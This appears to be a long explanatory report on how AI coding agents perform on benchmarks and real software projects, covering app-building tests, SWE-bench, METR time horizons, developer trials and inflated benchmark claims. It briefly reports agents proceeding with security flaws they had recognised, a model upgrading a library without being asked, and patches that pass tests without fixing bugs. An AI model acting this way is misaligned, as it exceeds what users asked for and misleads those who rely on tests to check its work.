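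A working to-do app shows that a model can turn an ordinary request into a program that runs. Some models still struggled with this in March 2026, when *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) reported that 14% of the web apps from the five weakest of 16 models never started. But a model could produce a working to-do app by pattern matching or by working out each step, and the finished page would look the same. The request would be a better test with one added rule, that nobody can tick off a task until the tasks it depends on are done. The model would then have to decide what happens when someone deletes a task that others depend on, or makes two tasks depend on each other so that neither can be finished.

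### From 10 pairs to 19,900

Two features that work separately may fail together. Ticking off a task and filtering the list are both simple, but if the filter shows only unfinished tasks, ticking one should make it disappear. With $n$ features, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so five features have 10 pairs and 200 features have 19,900. At a minute per pair, a tester could check the small app in ten minutes, but would need more than eight working weeks for the large one.

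The five features might be adding, ticking off, deleting, filtering and editing tasks. A presenter who adds three tasks, ticks one off, filters the list and deletes a task tests at most the six pairs among those four features. The demo leaves out the four pairs that involve editing, so it doesn't show what happens if someone edits a task until its text is blank.

A demonstration of a 200-feature system might show ten features, which make up 45 of the system's 19,900 pairs, or about 0.2%. Most pairs are harmless, since changing the font shouldn't affect the sales tax. But if even one pair in a hundred matters, 199 do, and ten features picked at random would include an average of only 0.45 of them. Good programmers reduce the problem by keeping features separate so that fewer pairs can affect each other, a skill that an app with five features hardly tests.

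### What the to-do app leaves out

Complex software also has kinds of requirements that a to-do app doesn't. Several of the examples below come from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving nearly all the code to an AI agent. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source programs made this way and audited 200 that were live on the internet.

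- Users leave requirements unstated, often because they don't know about them. One program put text from an outside source straight into its web page, which let attackers run their own code in visitors' browsers. The user hadn't asked for protection against that. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), 63.4% of the 369 requests for apps were not fully specified.
- Old code has to keep working. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe how GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked while modernizing an old application, which then routed two web requests differently.
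- Different parts of a program share data. In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a finance dashboard in which a valid transfer went through but the budget view didn't change.
- People need different permissions. In one audited program, the agent added an access check for new functions and left 11 older ones open to anybody.
- Outside services fail. A payment company may charge a customer's card and lose the connection before confirming it. If the shop tries again, the customer may pay twice.
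- Strangers attack anything on the internet. One live login page contained a note to add the password check later, and meanwhile let in anyone who entered a registered email address.
- The technology underneath gets old, and someone has to migrate the program to a newer version. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks is to move CityVoice, a web application, from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to 8.1 without changing its behavior.
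- Maintenance goes on for years. A program that runs code in the language Lua has to follow the language from version to version, and version 5.3 changed the results of some arithmetic that had been correct before.

Deng and colleagues found at least one security flaw in 91% of the programs they audited, and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 flaws high or critical. They didn't audit human-written programs in the same way, so this doesn't show that people would have done better.

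In a follow-up experiment, they returned projects to the state just before a flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short request, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. When they added that the code should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11.0%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than Terra on the short request. In about a fifth of the runs that brought a flaw back, the agent had explicitly recognized the risk and went ahead anyway. So in at least some of these failures, the model had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it unless something in the request prompted it to.

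### Letting two people share a list

Suppose Ana asks for one change to her to-do app, the ability to share her shopping list with Ben. On the screen, this takes a "Share" button and a box for an email address. But if Ben has no account, the app has to send him an invitation, which may end up in his spam folder or reach him after Ana has changed her mind.

A simple to-do app can keep Ana's tasks in her browser, where Ben can't access them. To share them with him, the app has to store them on a server and add accounts and logins. The database, which used to hold only tasks, now also has to hold people, lists and a record of who belongs to which list, because Ana can have several lists and each list can have several members. Somebody also has to move her existing tasks into the new structure without losing any.

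Edits can also conflict. Ana changes "milk" to "oat milk" on a train with no connection. Meanwhile, Ben buys milk and ticks it off. If Ana's phone later sends its whole copy of the task to the server, Ben's tick is lost. A common remedy is to number the versions. Both phones start from version 7, and Ben's tick creates version 8. When Ana's phone sends a change based on version 7, the server rejects it to avoid overwriting version 8, and the app combines the two changes, since one affects the text and the other the tick. The merge is technically correct, but the list now wrongly shows that Ben bought oat milk.

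Access rights come next. Ana may want her mother to see the list but not change it. With four roles (owner, editor, viewer and stranger) and four operations, there are 16 permissions to decide. When Ana was the only user, every operation was allowed. The server has to check every request, because someone can send a delete request even if the app hides the delete button. If Ana removes Ben, his phone may still hold changes that the server must now reject. If Ana deletes her account, someone has to decide whether Ben loses the list too.

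A presenter could demonstrate the new feature with two browser windows side by side, adding "eggs" in one and watching it appear in the other. The demonstration would succeed even if the app lost Ben's ticks and let strangers read the list.

None of this requires a logical leap. Experienced developers know all these problems, and a good model could probably explain any of them if asked. The hard part is noticing that one short request involves all of them, and finding solutions that work together.

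### Building an app from a page of instructions

Vals AI, a company that tests models, built Vibe Code Bench to measure this kind of work from scratch, which its staff called "zero to one" (Krishnan, 2025, *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*). A model gets a description of an app, less than a page long, and up to five hours to build it with a terminal, a browser, a database and practice versions of payment and email services. An AI agent then clicks through the finished app, following prepared tests. For a social media app, one test is to create an account, post something, comment on it and sign out.

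In March 2026, the top model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests. On 3 December, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. Fable took about 41 minutes and $22 per app. Between those dates, Vals AI changed the grading to require every step of a test to succeed instead of 90%, though a second model now also discards failures that the testing agent caused. Vals AI says the change lowered scores across the board, so the models have probably improved by more than the 22 points between March and December.

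In the March results, nearly half of the failures in apps that started came from features that were described but missing. Another 20% involved signing up, logging in or getting the right role, and 15% came from apps that blocked something they should have allowed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the tests for personal apps but 49% for companies' internal tools. It passed 71% for apps with no outside services and 30% for apps with both payments and email, although there were only seven of the latter. Models that tested their own apps more in the browser tended to score higher. The benchmark doesn't measure security or how easy the code is to maintain.

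An average of 83.5% could mean that five apps in six are perfect and the sixth is useless, or that nearly every app has something wrong with it. Qiao and colleagues, who work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, therefore also counted the apps in which everything essential worked. In their November 2026 results, five models averaged 87.7% on individual tasks, but everything essential worked in only 51.5% of their apps. The finance dashboard with the outdated budget scored 90%, even though it also turned a negative transfer into a positive one and asked the user to confirm it.

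The best of the five, Qwen3.8 Max, got 57.6% of its apps right, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 55.7%. The test did not include the newest American models. Luck mattered a good deal. When a model tried each problem three times, it both succeeded and failed on nearly half of them, on average. The 51.5% figure is also rough, because the AI judge agreed with people on only 83% of individual checks, and a single wrong verdict can fail a whole app.

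In these tests the model has a description to follow. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents real websites and phone apps to explore by looking and clicking, then had them build working copies. The best system, which used Kimi K3, fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements on a hidden list and partly reproduced another 52.2%. GPT-6 Sol fully reproduced 13.4%. One of the originals was Trello, roughly a to-do list for teams, and most of its requirements concerned automation. Across the websites, agents earned about 6% of the available credit for automation and recurring events, compared with 49% for browsing and navigation.

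Some of these failures may come from poor exploration, because the best system reached only about 38% of the listed features, judging by the screenshots. But Xu and colleagues didn't score anything that involved several users, payments, live data or outside services, so the scores understate how hard the originals are to reproduce.

Results get worse after the first version. The ten agents in *FeatureArc* (2026) got the first stage of a new feature right 62.7% of the time, but the whole feature worked on the final code in only 28.5% of cases. Zeng and colleagues set longer projects, with 5 to 15 steps of several hours each, and made agents continue from their own earlier code. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step of a project only 18.5% of the time. Errors add up, as they do in Tower of Hanoi, and they also stay in the code that the next step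 builds on.

### When a small app is enough

Many people need only a small app. Someone who wants to track their habits doesn't need to share data with colleagues or set permissions. If the app breaks, they will notice and can have it repaired or replaced. A model that produces such an app in an hour has done something useful, regardless of what the app shows about the model's reasoning.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (October 2026) describes a primary-school teacher who made an app for organizing school trips. She worked out what it should do, tested it and got its bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The case study presents this as proof that almost anybody can do the same. A follow-up, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), mentions that her co-author had added technical instructions on database design, so she had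 some expert help. But she got an app that fitted her work, and few schools would have paid a developer for one.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) similarly says that medical staff who build their own tools with an ordinary chat assistant must check all the code themselves for mistakes and security flaws. Few clinicians could do that, and such checks matter more for a tool that affects patients than for a list of habits.

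Small apps can also grow. An app for school trips needs no permissions while it is only on the teacher's computer. If parents can log in to sign up their children, it may soon hold names, phone numbers and allergies. Every question about Ana's shopping list then comes up again, with much more at stake. About one in nine of the programs that Deng and colleagues collected was already live on the internet.

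## How well agents handle large software projects

Most professional programming consists of changing existing programs that other people depend on. To test how agents handle this work, researchers have given them old bugs from real projects, compared them with people on timed tasks, run trials with working developers, and had agents build whole systems. Agents tend to do worse the closer a test comes to ordinary work, though newer models have done much better than older ones.

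### Fixing a bug that somebody has already fixed

The best-known test, SWE-bench, uses bugs that people reported and fixed in open-source projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Grading is automated, and nobody reads the patch. As Epoch AI explains, software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

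Suppose a calendar app crashes when someone opens 29 February. One test opens that date and fails until the crash is gone, while others check that 28 February and 1 March still work. A proper fix passes all of these tests, but a patch that shows 1 March instead of 29 February might pass too if no test checks which date is on the screen.

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects, and companies quoted their scores on it for the next year and a half. OpenAI recommended dropping the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them, or about one in six of all 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote only correct code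 could therefore have stalled at about 84%.

The other problem was contamination. The bugs and their fixes are public, and a model that has memorized a fix can pass even an unfair test by reproducing the exact detail it checks for. A score of 90% might therefore have been a worse sign than 82%, because it might have reflected more memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

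OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI built it from a wider range of projects, including private ones that models are less likely to have seen, and chose bigger changes. According to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro with the same scaffolding. Pro's problems are harder, so even a model with no memory of either set would do worse on it. The two scores alone can't show how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from leakage, so they don't support the site's conclusion that half of the apparent skill was leakage.

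### Whether anyone would accept the patch

SWE-bench Pro still relies on tests to judge patches. To see what tests miss, METR (2026) had maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review patches written by agents from 2024 and 2025. According to daily.dev, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches and would have merged about half of those that passed the tests. They rejected many patches for reasons other than style. The Decoder reports that some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

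The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, though their projects had accepted them all. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The correction is sensible, but when maintainers reject nearly a third of the patches their own projects once accepted, a difference of a few points between agents is weak evidence that one is better.

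METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it thinks better prompting would probably help. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would. No one seems to have rerun the study with models from late 2026. In June 2026, the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would accept a patch. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks. They also wrote the scoring guides, which cover six aspects of a patch, including whether it behaves correctly and whether it breaks existing functionality.

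### How long a task can be

Bug fixes are mostly short tasks. METR's other measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than completing any single step.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

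$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the task length at which that chance is one half, and $\beta$ is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Those two numbers make $\beta$ about 0.8, and the rest of the curve follows:

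| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The top row is an extrapolation. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon properly. Even so, the horizon for work where an agent must be right nearly every time is likely to be far below the number in the headlines.

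The accumulation of small errors, as in Tower of Hanoi, can't explain the whole gap. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. In METR's breakdown of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks GPT-5 does reliably will therefore get much better results than the average.

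A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The human times come from people new to the code, like a freelancer on the first day, so an expert who has spent years on a project might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, leaving few that could set an upper limit on its ability, and METR's David Rein said the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In May, METR added a warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of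 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the new measurements recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This rate agrees with the older figures, since going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about 15 months, which matches the time that had passed since GPT-5.

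Statisticians have found weaknesses in the time-horizon trend, but none that eliminates it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that for models, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold increase. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

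A more basic objection is that the tasks are too neat. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR acknowledges this on its own page, and adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. For the November update, it therefore tried tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and neither is programming, but a senior developer's work requires a good deal of similar judgment.

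### Nineteen percent slower, in early 2025

METR has also measured how AI affects developers working on code they already know. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for an average of five years. The developers picked real tasks from their own to-do lists, split large ones into pieces that would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

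The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, but afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. Dubach (2026) puts the gap between the believed and measured effects at 39 percentage points. The margin of error for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%.

At about the same time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of roughly an hour on METR's neat tasks, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that would take a newcomer an hour. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because such a model may have little to offer someone who has known the code for five years and must also review its output and fix its failures.

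The 19% figure, which people still quote, describes the tools of early 2025. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it gave up on getting a reliable answer from that experiment because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it.

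An experiment can understate AI's benefit if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the other five. AI would save her 25% of her time overall. If she keeps the first five out of the experiment because she might be randomly assigned to do them without AI, the experiment will measure no benefit.

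The estimates that METR (2026) published in February may be unreliable. They put the change in task time at −18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and −4% for new recruits, and both ranges of uncertainty include a 9% slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, rightly criticizes posts that presented the −18% estimate as a proven 18% boost. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the same data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, perhaps by much more than the experiment could detect.

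METR (2026) then ran a survey, published in May, in which the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Looking back, respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down developers in the trial without their noticing. METR's staff, who know the trial's result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

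Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead of relying on people's impressions. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change that OpenAI merged. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. However, the estimates depend on how much code a change contains, and agents tend to write long solutions, which can make the work seem greater than it was.

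### A browser and a compiler

The most ambitious attempts left out the human developer. In January 2026, Cursor, the company behind the editor, had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. A browser, which turns the code of any web page into what people see, is one of the most complicated programs in everyday use. According to Cursor, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code across 1,000 files. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

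The result could display real pages. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes its rendering of the Google homepage as mostly correct, but with wrongly styled buttons, a huge plus icon floating near one of them, and a garbled name on the tab. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). His post got over six million views.

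Willison had recently predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought that date might be three years too late. He had said it would be feasible because the web has public standards and large sets of tests for whether a browser follows them, which he called "the cheat code". Few companies have comparable standards and tests for their own software. Cursor doesn't seem to have published the cost, but it mentions trillions of tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $1 million.

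About three weeks later, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, described a smaller project with a better result. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three families of processors, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis.

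Carlini had prepared the project thoroughly. The agents could run existing test suites for C compilers, and for Linux they had GCC, an established compiler that programmers have been improving since the 1980s. At first all 16 agents kept running into the same bug in Linux and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini came up with the clever idea of having GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler only the rest. If Linux then worked, the bug had to involve one of the files that GCC had compiled. Halving the set of possible files each time finds one bad file among a thousand in ten rounds, and different agents can look for different bugs.

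The compiler still needed GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong team of undergraduates might build. That is high praise for $20,000 of computing, though the design the agents implemented has been in textbooks for decades.

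The largest piece of agent-written code since then is probably the Riemann proof of November 2026. It is over a hundred times as long as the compiler, yet every step is valid. The agents had a better model and an expert guiding them, but they also had Lean, a checker that rejects every error. Carlini's agents had only a partial check, and Cursor's had even less. The success of the three projects seems to have depended more on the checker than on their size. Lean does not reject unnecessary code, however, and the proof came out about 230 times longer than it needed to be.

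Agents have also worked on code that companies rely on. Cursor used them to move its own product from one interface framework to another. The work took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new code passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review. At Google, agents and developers together completed a complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Migrations suit agents because the old version shows exactly what the new one must do.

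### What the laboratories see in their own code

The AI companies' own programming is the most realistic test reported so far. The conditions are also favorable, since these companies know the models best and can spend freely. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that some researchers' agents run up $23,000 in computing costs in a day.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI wrote the code for 91.3% of changes, but only 11.9% counted as fully autonomous. These figures appear to come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model. The Chinese business site Huxiu explains that "fully autonomous" meant fewer than three rounds of human instructions, so a change could count even if a person had stepped in to correct it once.

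Agents might still be able to do some of the other 88% of the work by themselves. People may have given a third instruction because they changed their minds, and nobody tested what would have happened without it. The 11.9% of changes may also have been the simplest ones, so the figure doesn't show much about difficulty. The figures do show that "AI wrote the code" and "AI did the job" are very different claims. The lab also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October, although by 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

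OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the same question within the company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Programming is a verifiable domain, and OpenAI has strong reason to make its agents good at it.

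*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data like these with extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam's extrapolation gives the best models on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

An 80% horizon is a harsh measure of real work. If more than a fifth of assigned tasks are impossible as stated, or depend on something the agent can't access, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. The problem affects the 50% figures less. At a 50% success rate, the best models can handle METR's neat tasks up to about a week long, while OpenAI's agents can handle the company's own research tasks up to perhaps three hours long, roughly a tenth as much. The tasks and models differ,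 so this is only a rough guide to how much performance drops between a tidy benchmark and a real workplace.

A three-hour task is still far larger than a to-do app, and no model could do one of this kind in early 2025. For projects with a precise specification and thorough tests, most of the gap between demonstrations and real projects has closed, and agents can now build a compiler that once needed a team for about the price of a used car. Agents have improved much less at deciding what the program should do, noticing what the request left out, and keeping the design simple enough for the next change. They can help with all of this, but people still have to check the results, which takes time from the developers who know the code best. Better tests may therefore improve a company's results with agents as much as a better model would.

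## What companies claim about reasoning, and what was shown

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it had designed the model to spend more time thinking before responding. It also said the next version did about as well as PhD students on hard test questions in physics, chemistry and biology. "Reasoning", "thinking" and "PhD-level" have been common in the industry's advertising since.

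### A program called G0034

Programmers give parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL to remind themselves what each part is for. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it did some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell later included the lure of such names in her list of fallacies in thinking about AI, according to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023).

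Quanta Magazine applies the idea to "reasoning" and "thinking tokens", and replacing such terms with a meaningless label like G0034 works quite well. If a company says that its G0034 model writes text before it answers and gets more answers right as a result, the claim is still useful because anyone can measure both things. But Bubeck told the magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would". If the model is G0034ing like a human would, it isn't clear what he means or how anyone could test it.

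Reasoning has no unit of measurement comparable to horsepower. Quanta Magazine accepts the usual reply that people have to call it something, and compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", a word that nobody takes to mean an engine contains horses. But one horsepower is about 746 watts, so a buyer can measure whether an engine delivers 200 horsepower. The nearest equivalent for reasoning is the "reasoning effort" setting on many models, which roughly controls how much text a model writes before it answers.

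Kambhampati is less forgiving. He describes a mindset of claiming abilities now because the claims might come true later, and says, "That's not science. That is investment." McDermott was also harsh, but he expected people in other fields to have equally bad faults.

The label "PhD-level" began with a measurement. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that experts with PhDs get 65% right and skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's launch on 3 September 2026, reports a score of 96.0%. The label is accurate for that test, but universities award PhDs for years of work on an unsolved problem, which includes noticing that an approach is failing and admitting what one doesn't know. Since the proofs of 2026, the label has understated some of the models' abilities,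 though it still overstates others.

### How to make a headline score

In the same announcement, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but in its own table Astra scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' combined index of tests, 61.2 to 65.7. OpenAI also called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra led on only three of the six coding tests OpenAI listed.

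The choice of tests can change a model's rank. On 4 September, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI had found a major advance. Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by only 0.3 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis (2026) then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions, and reported on 9 September that Astra led Sol by six points on the new version and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place.

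Reporting only the best score across effort settings can also inflate results. OpenAI noted that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", and Astra has six settings. If all six are equally good and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of one point, the best of the six will be about 1.3 points too high on average. That is small, but OpenAI put Astra only 2.1 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. That lead was probably real, since Artificial Analysis found a gap of seven points in its own runs.

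A company can also count several tries as one. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. For Sol, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's failures had been plain bad luck, four attempts would have solved

$$1 - (1 - 0.559)^4 \approx 96\%$$

of the tasks. In fact nearly a third of them defeated it every time. The higher number is fair for work in which a program can pick out the successful attempt. Otherwise the customer gets the lower one.

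Contamination is harder to spot, but OpenAI looked for it in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination exactly, but it shows that Astra can't exploit every flaw despite its original score of 100%.

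Companies sometimes publish scores from a different version of a model than the one they release. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI tested the o3 released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, though Epoch used a newer version of the problem set and OpenAI may have allowed more computing. Also in April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 came second on a popular chatbot leaderboard. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Meta denied boosting its results, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

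Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed its reported scores several times. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Nearly all the published scores on that tier match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the ten-point drop was probably four problems. OpenAI said most tests have a few points of noise and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They added that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Some of the changes favored Anthropic, so haste seems a likelier explanation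 than a deliberate plan, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to find out what the goal is and how everything works. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. It ran Astra with two harnesses, which is another word for the scaffolding around a model. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in percent, were:

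| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's, it also keeps its hidden chain of thought, and software condenses the history when it gets too long. Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's settings and its reasoning switched off than it did in its best result in the standard harness.

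OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, before Astra existed. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent use the same settings, so the company had a good case that the official score understated its product's ability.

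Either number can therefore be fair. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products, and the 62.7% allows a comparison with other companies' models under equal conditions. But OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score in the table is nearly 13 times Sol's, but it is eight times Sol's when both models use the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had repeated the mismatched comparison. The same table listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, though that model completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

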